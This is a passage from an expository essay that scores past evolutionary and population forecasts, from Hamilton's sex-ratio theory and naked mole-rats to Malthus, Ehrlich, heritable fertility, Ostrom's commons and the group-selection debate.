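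Hamilton already knew of many insects and mites with an excess of daughters, so explaining the excess was an accommodation. His prediction that the proportion of sons would rise with the number of mothers was new, and it is probably the most precise success in this section. Some species don't follow it. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* discusses wasps that have very few sons even when many mothers share a patch. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, extended the theory to mothers who may be sisters, and the extended version agrees with observations of one wasp family. But those observations prompted the extension, so the agreement is another accommodation.

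### Alexander's imaginary mammal

Eusocial animals live in groups of several generations, in which a few members breed and the rest help raise the young. In the early 1970s biologists knew of eusocial insects but no eusocial vertebrates. Hamilton had suggested that bees, ants and wasps were prone to eusociality because full sisters share more genes with each other than they would with their own daughters. The entomologist Richard Alexander thought that parental care and a safe nest mattered more. Critics asked why, in that case, no bird or mammal was eusocial.

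Alexander responded by describing what a eusocial vertebrate would be like. *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (Braude 1997) lists twelve features of his description. The animal would be a rodent that lived entirely underground in the African tropics, in hard clay, and ate large tubers. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow but could be driven off by one or a few defenders. Alexander presented the idea in lectures in 1975 and 1976. At one in Flagstaff, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan said it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, whose social life nobody had yet worked out. Jennifer Jarvis, who studied the species, reported in 1981 that it was eusocial.

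The accounts differ. Gadagkar (2021), in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*, writes that Jarvis found the real animal under the influence of Alexander's lectures. In Science News' *Naked and Not*, Jarvis recalls that she was already puzzled because her captive animals kept fighting and she never seemed to catch a breeding female, and that the explanation came to her while she was corresponding with Alexander. None of the three accounts cites a written copy of the twelve features from 1975 or 1976, and Braude's appeared two decades later, when it would have been easy to remember the list as closer to the real animal than it was.

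Even an accurate list would not show that these conditions cause eusociality. Braude, Holtze and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly long survival of premature conclusions about naked mole-rat biology*, find no common selective force behind sociality in burrowing rodents, and note that sociality is more common in mammals that live above ground. They also doubt that naked mole-rat workers form distinct castes, and report that some colonies have had two queens. The workers are not permanently sterile either. *Workload distribution in wild Damaraland mole-rat groups* points out that females of both the naked and the Damaraland species start to breed once separated from their group, unlike the workers of some eusocial insects.

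Alexander's prediction still counts against the idea that eusociality requires the unusual genetics of bees and wasps, since mole-rats inherit genes as other mammals do. Some biologists then suggested that inbreeding made members of a colony unusually close relatives. But the evidence came mostly from animals in a small population in southern Kenya, and Braude and colleagues cite a wider survey that found no inbreeding north of the Athi River.

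Alexander made his prediction by comparing species to see which conditions occurred together. He measured neither heritability nor selection. The prediction was a striking success, but it is a single case, Alexander gave no odds, and it concerned what already existed rather than what would happen next.

### When wild animals fail to respond

The breeder's equation works well on farms and in laboratories, but wild populations often don't change as it predicts. For example, among the Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of islands off Scotland, larger sheep are more likely to survive the winter and body size is partly heritable. The sheep should therefore have become bigger, but they became about 5% smaller in just over two decades.

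Arpat Ozgul and colleagues investigated this in 2009 with a version of the Price equation that accounts for age. They separated the yearly change in average weight into parts due to survival, reproduction, growth and the difference between mothers and their lambs. Selection favoured larger sheep, but its contribution was small. Most of the shrinkage came from slower growth. Winters had become milder, so small, slow-growing lambs that would once have died now survived. Young ewes also tended to have lambs smaller than they themselves had been at birth, and both effects worked against selection.

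In other cases the measured selection may not act on genes at all. Loeske Kruuk and colleagues found in 2002 that red deer stags with larger antlers on the Scottish island of Rum had more offspring and that antler size was heritable, yet antlers did not get larger. The likely reason is that well-fed stags grow larger antlers and also win more fights, while the genes for large antlers give little or no advantage. The breeder's equation assumes that the trait itself causes the success, so when food or health causes both, it predicts an evolutionary change that does not happen.

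Other explanations include selection that changes direction from year to year, as in the Grants' finches, and genes that improve one trait while making another worse. Some predicted responses may also be too small to detect in a few decades of data.

Selection in the wild can be strong and produce real genetic change while the animals look the same or even get worse. Timothée Bonnet and colleagues (2022) used long-term family records from 19 populations of wild birds and mammals to estimate the genetic variation in lifetime reproductive success. By a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, that variation determines how fast selection would raise average fitness if nothing else changed. The estimated rate averaged about 18.5% per generation, roughly twice earlier estimates. At that rate, average fitness would increase more than fivefold in ten generations. Wild populations do not grow like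 that, so something must be cancelling most of the gain, such as worse weather, new diseases or rivals that are also improving.

### Do viruses always become milder?

Many people believe that viruses evolve to become harmless, because a virus that kills its host has nowhere to live. The idea goes back at least to the bacteriologist Theobald Smith in the late nineteenth century. Its best-known test began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits.

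The original strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits. Within a few years, the virologist Frank Fenner found that somewhat milder strains had replaced it. This appeared to support the theory, but the most common strains still killed between 70% and 95% of laboratory rabbits and remained the most common for decades.

Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from the skin of one rabbit to another. A strain that kills quickly has little time to spread, while a very mild one produces too little virus in the skin to be picked up often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deadly strain infects one new rabbit a day for 10 days, an intermediate one 0.9 a day for 20 days, and a mild one 0.2 a day for 40 days. They produce 10, 18 and 8 new infections, so the intermediate strain spreads most. Selection favours the strain that causes the most new infections, so a lower death rate helps a strain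 only if it increases that number.

The rabbits also evolved resistance, and in one area of Australia the share killed by a standard strain fell from about 90% to 25% within seven years. A more aggressive virus may spread better among rabbits that can fight off the infection. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that viruses collected in the 1990s were again extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits, which had no evolved resistance, and that some caused a new form of the disease in which the immune system collapsed.

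The belief was right about the first few years but wrong about the later direction and the end point, so it does not hold as a general law.

### The forecast of falling intelligence

In 1937 the psychologist Raymond Cattell forecast in *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* that average IQ in Britain would fall by about three points per generation, or one point a decade. He had tested children in the city of Leicester and in rural Devon and found that those with lower scores tended to come from larger families. He reasoned that if intelligence was inherited and less able parents had more children, the average had to fall. Many educated people shared this fear, and Cattell and other eugenicists used it to argue that the state should influence who had children.

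Unlike Fleming's warning, the forecast had a direction, a size and a rate. It was also testable, because Scottish researchers had given an intelligence test to almost every eleven-year-old in the country in 1932, 87,498 children in all. In 1947 they gave the same test to another 70,805, largely to see whether scores were falling. The average had risen from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76. Children from large families still scored lower, as Cattell had worried, with a correlation of about −0.28 between score and family size.

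Cattell also returned to Leicester in 1949, thirteen years after the first tests, and tested a new group of ten-year-olds. The forecast implied that scores would have fallen by about 1.3 points, but they had risen by 1.28.

Cattell suggested that better schooling and more practice with tests might be hiding a genetic decline. That was plausible, but it was not the original forecast, and the rise was much larger than a little practice could explain. The political scientist James Flynn showed in the 1980s that scores had been increasing in many countries, by about three points a decade in the United States between 1932 and 1978. Researchers still disagree about how much of this "Flynn effect" comes from schooling, health, smaller families or familiarity with abstract puzzles, but the rise was too fast to be genetic.

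The original measure of selection was also flawed, because it relied on tests of schoolchildren and so left out adults who had no children. In 1962 James Higgins, Elizabeth Reed and Sheldon Reed used family records from Minnesota that included childless siblings. People with very low scores had large families if they had children, but many had none. Once the childless were included, the link between low scores and having more children almost disappeared.

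Genetic data later showed some selection. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues scored Icelanders on gene variants associated with more years of education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Kong and colleagues estimated that this would lower IQ by about 0.04 points per decade, or perhaps 0.3 if the score included every relevant variant. The conversion to IQ is rough because the variants affect education, which is not the same as intelligence. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the decline Cattell forecast and a tenth of the rise Flynn found.

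IQ scores have since fallen in a few countries, but this doesn't show that the forecast was right. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores among Norwegian men born after the mid-1970s fell by as much between older and younger brothers as in the whole population. Differences in how many children each family has cannot explain a decline within families, so the cause must be environmental.

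Cattell's forecast was clearly wrong. Selection was acting in roughly the direction he feared, but it was too weak to determine whether scores rose or fell.

### What separated the hits from the misses

Measuring heritability and selection was not enough to make a forecast accurate. Biologists had measured both far better in Soay sheep than Fleming had in bacteria, yet the sheep shrank when they were expected to grow larger, while Fleming correctly predicted resistance to penicillin.

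The outcomes differed mainly because selection was stronger, relative to everything else that was changing, in some cases than in others. An effective dose of penicillin kills nearly all the susceptible bacteria it reaches, and few other changes affect them as much. Moving the guppies to a new stream removed a major cause of death for the whole experiment. For the sheep, changes in the weather affected growth more than selection did. For intelligence, selection accounted for at most a few tenths of a point a decade, while other causes added about three points.

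A forecaster can estimate how much selection should change a trait per generation and compare that with how much the trait has recently changed for other reasons. If the expected change from selection is smaller, even the direction of the overall change is uncertain. Cattell could not have known about the Flynn effect in 1937, but British children had been getting taller for decades, too quickly for selection to be the cause. This was good evidence that living conditions could change a heritable trait within a generation.

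## Will people change the conditions? Population forecasts since Malthus

Cattell's forecast failed because living conditions raised test scores faster than selection could lower them. Nobody had set out to prove Cattell wrong, but people can also change conditions on purpose, especially if they have heard a forecast and dislike it. Population forecasts are a good place to look for such responses because they have alarmed people for more than two centuries.

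### Malthus's two series

The English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, as a reply to writers who expected society to keep improving. The argument has four steps:

1. People need food.
2. Sexual desire is constant, so a population with enough food keeps doubling.
3. Food production can at best grow by the same amount in each period.
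4. Something must therefore always hold the population down to what the food supply allows.

Malthus took the doubling time from the United States, where the population had doubled in about 25 years. He guessed the food series and thought his guess was generous.

| Years from the start | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population if nothing checks it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 512 |
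| Food | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Malthus used the gap between the two series to show how strong the checks on population had to be, not to predict that the population would grow 512-fold. Some checks, such as disease and war, raise the death rate, while others, chiefly late marriage, lower the birth rate. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) quotes his warning that if all of these proved too weak, "gigantic inevitable famine" would reduce the population. He expected most people to stay poor, because any improvement in their lives would lead them to have more children, who would use up the gain.

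The claim about population growth failed first. French couples were already having fewer children in Malthus's lifetime, and births per woman in Britain began a long decline in the 1870s, even though people were eating better. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Malthus regarded contraception as a vice and did not expect married couples who could afford more children to use it widely.

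The claim about food failed later, mostly after 1950. Malthus's series implies that food production would have grown by about a third between the early 1960s and the early 2020s. But Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger* reports that the world's cereal yields per hectare tripled in six decades.

Malthus illustrated the series with a world population of a thousand million, which was close to the real figure. On that basis, there would have been enough food for ten thousand million people by 2023, when the population was only about eight thousand million. So the drop in births alone would have prevented the disaster in Malthus's calculation.

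### A better description of the past

Malthus's theory explained the past better than it predicted the future. It implies that societies in the distant past with better tools or soil should have ended up with more people, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better technology and more productive land went with significantly denser populations, but had no significant effect on income per person.

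A dense population might itself produce more inventions, which would create the same pattern, so Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that did not depend on later population growth. Collins explains in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology* that they used the date when each society took up farming, because an early start gave a lasting technological lead.

The result on income is the weaker of the two, because an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist and estimates of income in the year 1000 are rough, partly because some of them assume that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Malthus also seems to have overrated famine. Our World in Data cites historians who think that everyday malnutrition and disease did more than famine to hold populations down. Even so, Malthus could not have known how technology, density and income would correlate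 across countries, so his theory deserves some credit for predicting the pattern, not just accommodating it.

These population forecasts don't involve selection among variants. Malthus described competition for resources among people who do not differ in any inherited trait that affects how many children they leave. Charles Darwin added such differences to Malthus's struggle for food after reading the essay in 1838. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, also credited Malthus. The failure of Malthus's forecast is therefore evidence against projecting a pressure into the future and assuming that people will go on behaving as before, as many selection arguments do, but not against selection itself.

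### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, who later lost the bet on metal prices, revived the argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968) but, unlike Malthus, said how many people would die and when. He forecast that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

By the scoring rules set out earlier, the famine forecast and the death-rate forecast are both clear misses. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* reports that famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the century before. These totals leave out famines with fewer than 100,000 deaths, but small famines could not make up a difference of hundreds of millions. The world's death rate fell during the 1970s. CEI's *The Real Population Bomb* reports that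 food production per person rose by 26.5% in the 40 years after the book appeared. CEI is a free-market advocacy group, but Our World in Data also finds that food supply per person rose in every region as populations grew.

In 2006 Ehrlich told VOA News that measures put in place after warnings "by me and others" had reduced the number of large famines. A warning can make its own forecast false by leading people to prevent the disaster. But Ehrlich's defence works only if the forecaster said that action could help and the action came after the warning.

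Ehrlich's forecast fails on both counts. He wrote that the famines would come despite any crash programme begun then, so a successful rescue contradicts his forecast. The main rescue was also already under way. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had been developing high-yielding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and in 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed. The Indian wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, too soon for a book published in 1968 to have contributed much.

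Earlier warnings have a better claim to have influenced events. Fear of famine in Asia was one reason American foundations paid for the research on wheat and rice. Organised family planning also had some effect on births. In Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in about half the villages in 1977. Fertility in those villages fell to roughly 15% below the level in the others. But fertility in Brazil fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to fewer than three by the early 1990s without a national programme to reduce it. Warnings probably sped up the fall in births in some countries, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

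Much of the decline in famine deaths had little to do with population. Similar weather caused famines in northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s. The earlier famine killed between 9 and 13 million people and the later one about half a million. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to better transport, which allowed relief to arrive quickly. In most famines of the past century, war, oppression or gross mismanagement kept food from people who needed it, which is also why the improvement could reverse. The World Peace Foundation finds that famine killed as many people in five recent years as in all of 1990–2000.

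Some responses to population warnings did great harm. Demsas recalls that Ehrlich wanted the United States to help India run a coercive sterilisation campaign. During India's 1975–77 state of emergency, officials carried out about eight million sterilisations in a single year, many under pressure or by force.

Ehrlich also argued in 2006 that famine had become "dispersed", with ten to fifteen million people a year dying because they lacked an adequate diet. That may fairly describe chronic hunger, but it changes the measure after the result is known. Chronic hunger was common before 1968 too, and Ehrlich had forecast that the death rate would rise.

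### Selection for wanting children

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that even if falling birth rates had averted the problem Malthus predicted, selection might eventually bring it back. For most of history, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they wanted them. Contraception lets people have sex without having children. Those who use it to have small families leave fewer descendants than those who dislike it, forget to use it or want many children. If these inclinations run in families, the second group will in time replace the first. Unlike Malthus's argument, this one includes variation, inheritance and differences in fitness.

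The ecologist Garrett Hardin used the same reasoning to argue against relying on voluntary restraint in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). If a government asked people to have fewer children for the common good, the most conscientious would comply and the rest wouldn't, so the rest would raise a larger share of the next generation. If children take after their parents, each appeal would leave fewer people who will respond to the next one. Hardin noted that the argument holds whether children get the attitude from genes or from upbringing.

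But much depends on how reliably parents pass on the attitude. In a hypothetical country, 5% of women have three children each and the other 95% have 1.5. If all children copy their parents, the ratio of the large-family group to the rest doubles every generation, and the group makes up half the population after about four generations, or 130 years.

Now suppose that 40% of the children from large families choose small ones. If we ignore deaths in childhood, each person in the large-family group leaves 1.5 children, of whom 0.9 stay in the group, so the group shrinks by a tenth each generation. It still shrinks more slowly than the rest of the population, so its share grows, but only to 20%. Average fertility rises from about 1.6 to 1.8 and stays there, below the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself, so the population dies out despite selection for large families.

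### How heritable is fertility?

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) collects evidence that family size is partly genetic. Most estimates for modern populations put the heritability between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danes born in 1968–69, the 8.8% who had four or more siblings produced 15.1% of the births to that age group by the end of 1994. Upbringing could explain that pattern, but in twin studies, which can separate genetic effects from those of upbringing, genes mostly account for more of the variation in family size than the family home does.

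Heritability has also changed over time. In Danish women born from 1870 onwards, it rose from close to zero to between 0.4 and 0.5 as family sizes fell. The low starting point is expected, because selection tends to use up variation in any trait closely tied to the number of offspring. Once couples could choose how many children to have, differences that had hardly mattered before, such as how much someone wanted a large family, began to affect how many they had. But a further change in conditions could change which differences matter, as Collins and Page acknowledge.

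Their projection takes the United Nations' method of the time and replaces one assumption. The UN assumed that once a country had completed the shift to small families, its fertility would settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page instead used a version of the breeder's equation:

Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and Δf is its change over five years. The heritability, h², is 0.3, and g is 6, the number of five-year steps in a generation. θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in. It is larger than f because a family with six children is counted six times and a woman without children isn't counted. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ equal to f + 1. The selection differential, θ − f, is therefore one child, and fertility should rise by 0.3/6, or 0.05 children, every five years,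 which is 0.3 per generation.

By the end of the century, this small effect raises average fertility in Europe to 2.46 in their model, compared with 1.83 without heritability, and the world's population to 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. They estimate a less than 5% chance that the world's population stops growing this century.

### Late but not refuted

Fertility has since fallen. The UN's latest projections, published in 2024, give an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the peak much sooner, in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They also found fertility still trending downward in 219 countries and territories and clearly levelling off in none, according to a Chinese news report,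 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026).

| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and Page, with heritability | none before 2100 | 12.4 billion |
| Collins and Page, without heritability | none before 2100 | 11.3 billion |
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion in 2056 | falling after the peak |

Including heritability raised the projected population for 2100 by 1.1 billion. The UN's later projection is 1.1 billion lower than the one without heritability, so a few years of lower births changed the forecast by as much as eight decades of selection were expected to.

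An earlier version of the argument has done worse. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a recent rise in births in rich countries was the start of a broad increase to above replacement level. Instead, fertility fell in Finland from about 1.9 births per woman in 2010 to about 1.25 in 2024, and in the United States from about 2.1 in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024. The US decline was about 0.3 per decade, three times as fast as selection should raise fertility in Collins and Page's model. The claim that the increase had already begun was wrong. The claim that fertility will eventually rise above replacement level had no date, so it can't be scored yet.

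The longer forecast is still open. People who want large families still have more children than people who don't, and some of the difference still passes to the next generation. Fertility also can't fall below zero, so whatever is pushing it down must weaken eventually, while selection can continue. Charles Galton Darwin thought the process might take hundreds of generations, which means thousands of years, and the contraceptive pill has been on sale for little more than two. Collins and Page expected sooner results, but even in their model the world average starts to rise only around 2060, as the economist Robin Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*

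The Amish, a religious community in North America with large families, show that such growth can last. Their population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now. At their recent pace of doubling every 20 years or so, they would match the present population of the United States in about two centuries. But this depends on most of their children staying Amish, as the great majority now do, and on land, work and outside conditions continuing to permit that growth.

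Fertility could also stay low for a very long time. Collins and Page discuss a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which selection restores high fertility after a decline, unless new ways of life that compete with raising children keep appearing. In a reply to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a co-author of the 2018 paper called heritability a force acting against the decline and accepted that a return to above-replacement fertility was an open question. That position is more cautious than the paper's title and seems about right. There would be strong reason to doubt the forecast if the children of large families stopped having more children than other people, or if too many of them left for small-family life, as in the example above.

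### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Hardin's essay is better known for its story about a pasture that anyone may use. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". With ten herders, for example, an extra animal might earn its owner $100 and do $300 of damage, shared equally among the ten. The owner bears $30 of that damage and comes out $70 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each bears $300 of damage and ends up $200 worse off.

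Hardin's argument about herders is about incentives and works even if every herder is identical. It becomes a selection argument only if herders who hold back go out of business and others take their place. Hardin also applied it to births, arguing that parents in a welfare state do not bear the full cost of their children. He thought the only remedy was coercion that people agreed to impose on one another. Yet births fell below replacement in nearly every welfare state without any legal limit on family size. Raising children evidently still took enough of parents' money and time, and limited their careers enough, that they wanted fewer.

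In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined both cases in which users had managed a shared resource, such as a pasture, for decades or centuries and cases in which they had failed.

| Place | What the users did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Törbel, Switzerland | Under a rule from 1517, villagers could graze only as many cows as they could feed through the winter | Pastures productive for centuries |
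| Valencia, Spain | Farmers took turns with irrigation water, hired guards and judged disputes at a weekly court | Lasted for more than 500 years |
| Alanya, Turkey | Fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day | Ended fights over the best spots |
| Bodrum, Turkey | Boat owners had no effective limit on the number of boats | Too many boats, falling profits |
| Mawelle, Sri Lanka | Fishers took turns on the beach, but nobody enforced the limit on new nets | Far more nets than the catch could pay for |

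The rules in Alanya are easy to enforce. A fisher who takes someone else's good spot will meet its rightful user there the same morning, and the others will back that person because they want their own turns protected. Honest fishers therefore do not lose out to cheats under these rules. Hardin's argument about conscience is weak on this point because it assumes that those who ignore the common good always do better.

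Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew for repeat offenders, and there was a cheap way to settle disputes. Governments let the users manage the resource, and large systems consisted of small groups nested inside bigger ones. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found these principles well supported.

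Ostrom's cases show that ruin isn't inevitable, but not how often users succeed, because she did not choose them at random. Hardin later conceded that his essay should have been about an *unmanaged* commons. The cases also show that users need to notice the damage in time, keep newcomers out and catch those who cheat, so these are the conditions to look for when asking whether people will head off a forecast disaster.

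Management can also fail when managers measure the resource badly. Canada took control of most of the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1977 and set catch limits, but its scientists overestimated the number of fish for years. By the time the government closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had collapsed.

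## What is being selected? The dispute over group selection

Wild animals can deplete their food faster than it recovers, as the Newfoundland fishery did. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist Vero Copner Wynne-Edwards argued that animals have evolved to breed less than they could, which keeps their numbers below the level at which food would run out. Biologists often appealed to "the good of the group" before the mid-1960s, as *Ronald Fisher and group selection* describes, but Wynne-Edwards went further than most by proposing a mechanism.

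### Wynne-Edwards's restrained animals

Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, a set of lecture notes, lays out the argument, which comes down to four steps:

1. A group that breeds without limit strips its food supply and may die out.
2. In some groups the members limit their own breeding, and they inherit this habit.
3. Those groups last longer and take over the places where others have died out.
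4. Restraint therefore spreads, even though each animal that practises it has fewer young than it could.

The animals also need to know how crowded they are. Wynne-Edwards suggested that mass gatherings, such as starlings wheeling over a roost at dusk, let the birds gauge their numbers and adjust their breeding to match. On Scottish moors, red grouse without a territory do not breed, and Wynne-Edwards took this as another way of limiting numbers, but these grouse may simply have lost the contest for territory.

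It follows that parents should usually raise fewer young than they could, and that those who hold back should leave fewer descendants than those who don't. The second prediction matters more, because a bird that gains from having a small family isn't sacrificing anything for its group.

### Counting chicks

The ornithologist David Lack had argued since the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. In a large brood each chick gets less food, so beyond some point an extra egg means fewer survivors. Lack's theory and Wynne-Edwards's therefore make different predictions about what happens when somebody adds a chick to a nest.

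Swifts in England usually lay two or three eggs. Lack's colleague Christopher Perrins added chicks to some nests to make broods of four. As Lack expected, fewer young survived on average from these than from broods of three.

Great tits in Wytham Wood, near Oxford, were harder to explain. They laid about 8.5 eggs on average, which looks like restraint, because clutches of about 12 produced the most survivors. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams had suggested in 1966 that a bird may leave more descendants over its lifetime by laying fewer eggs in a given year, because raising young wears parents out. Researchers in the Netherlands later gave kestrels extra chicks and found that the parents were more likely to die the following winter.

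In 1988 Richard Pettifor, Perrins and Robin McCleery reported an experiment in which they added chicks to some great tit nests and removed them from others. Pairs did best with about as many chicks as the eggs they had laid. A small clutch was therefore probably the best a pair could do, perhaps because its territory was poor. Lack's original rule was too simple, but the birds were not giving up descendants for the group. Wynne-Edwards's second prediction therefore failed for clutch size, the trait that biologists tested best.

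### The theoretical objections

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the fitness of the animal doing it and raises another's, whatever the motive. Restraint for the good of the group is altruistic in this sense, so a selfish animal in a restrained group would have more young than its neighbours. Sinervo adds that animals reproduce much faster than groups die out, so selfishness can spread for many generations before the group dies out.

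The biologist John Maynard Smith turned this objection into a model in 1964. In the model, mice live in haystacks. One mated female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mix and found new colonies. A haystack with only timid mice sends out the most young. But if a haystack contains any aggressive mice, they completely replace the timid ones before the colony breaks up, so timidity can survive only if many colonies start with no aggressive mice. Complete replacement was a harsh assumption, since a smaller advantage would leave some timid mice in the mixed haystacks. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) lists the conditions that biologists took from such models, including small groups, little migration and close relatedness within groups.

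Williams's book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) warned against mistaking a side effect for an adaptation. A deer herd's speed, for example, is a side effect of predators catching slow deer, not an adaptation produced by slow herds dying out. Williams also proposed that biologists explain an adaptation by the simplest kind of selection that could have produced it, and turn to a more complicated kind only if the simple one clearly fails. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, objects that this rule excludes group selection whenever anyone can think of an explanation at a lower level. The rule is sensible for choosing between explanations, but it isn't evidence about how often group selection matters.

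### A two-group example

Altruists can become a smaller share of every group and still become more common overall. In one example, group A has 80 altruists and 20 selfish members, and group B has the reverse. Both types have more offspring when their group has more altruists. Each selfish member leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the share of altruists in the group, and each altruist leaves 0.2 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

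| | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Altruists in next generation | Selfish members in next generation | Share of altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.4 | 2.6 | 192 | 52 | 80% → 78.7% |
| Group B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 24 | 112 | 20% → 17.6% |
| Both | | | 216 | 164 | 50% → 56.8% |

The altruists' overall share rises because group A, where most of them live, grows much faster. The Price equation can separate the effect of this difference in growth between the groups from the effect of the selfish members' advantage within each group. The first adds 8.5 percentage points to the altruists' share, and the second subtracts 1.7.

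The rise doesn't last if the same groups continue. Group A soon makes up almost the whole population, so its growth no longer raises the altruists' overall share much, while their share within the group keeps falling. With the same rules and no limit on numbers, the overall share peaks at 70% after five generations, falls below 50% by the sixteenth and then approaches zero.

Altruists keep gaining only if the new groups again differ in their share of altruists. If the 380 offspring mixed and formed two new groups with 56.8% altruists in each, the share would drop to 54.4% in the next generation. New groups can differ if a few relatives found each one, or if groups like B die out and offshoots of groups like A replace them. The differences also have to be large. If the groups had started with 60 and 40 altruists instead of 80 and 20, the overall share would have fallen at once, to 48.4%.

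### Wasps and mice

The wasps in Hamilton's theory of sex ratios form new groups in every generation. In the earlier example with two mothers, one who switches from 5 sons to 6 lowers her own score from 30 to 29.8 and the other mother's to 28.2. Her score is now the higher of the two, so selection within the patch favours more sons. But the patch now sends out 29 daughters instead of 30, so selection between patches favours fewer sons. The two pressures balance at Hamilton's ratio.

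Williams wrote in 1966 that an excess of females would be a sign of selection between groups, but he found no convincing case of such an excess. Hamilton described many the following year. Goodnight counts biased sex ratios among the "stunning successes" of explanations based on higher-level selection, and Wynne-Edwards's theory among the "dismal failures".

House mice are a less certain case. Males with one copy of a gene variant called the t-allele pass it on in 85–95% of their sperm instead of half, and males with two copies are sterile. Sinervo reports that Lewontin calculated an expected frequency of 0.70, but the frequency in wild populations was 0.36. Lewontin's explanation was that mice breed in small groups, often with only two males, and that a group dies out if both are sterile. Later researchers found that males with the t-allele father few young when a female mates with several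 males. This could also explain the low frequency, so the low frequency doesn't show that group extinction is responsible.

### Wade's beetles

The biologist Michael Wade tested selection between groups directly in the 1970s, using red flour beetles. Each group started with 16 adults in a small container of flour. After 37 days Wade counted the adults and chose which groups would supply the founders of the next set. In one treatment he chose the groups with the most adults, and in another those with the fewest. For comparison, he kept a set in which each group supplied the founders of its own successor, so that only selection within groups could act.

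The treatments diverged within three or four rounds of selection. After nine rounds, the groups Wade had selected for large numbers averaged 178 adults and those he had selected for small numbers averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Selection between groups had therefore produced a large inherited change, which many biologists had thought unlikely.

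But the small groups of beetles stayed small partly because they ate more of each other's eggs and larvae. Cannibalism met Wade's criterion as well as restraint would have, and it also helped the cannibal, who got a meal and had fewer competitors. Restraint would have put the individual at a disadvantage. When both can produce a small group, selection within groups favours cannibalism.

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky uses Wade's beetle experiment to argue that supporters of group selection had expected the outcome they found attractive. That seems fair to Wynne-Edwards but not to Wade, who did not set out to breed beetles that restrained their own reproduction. Even if groups that limit their numbers last longer, their members may do so in ways other than having fewer young. A forecaster should list every way of meeting the selection criterion, including the unpleasant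 ones, and ask which would also benefit individuals.

### Muir's hens

Hens in shared cages may peck each other to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began an experiment that treated the cage as the unit of selection. Muir housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports the results:

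| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer. Survival roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by about a third. By generation 6, mortality was close to the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone, which had no cage mates to attack them. Better conditions in the shared cages over the years could also have helped, but the improvement was very large.

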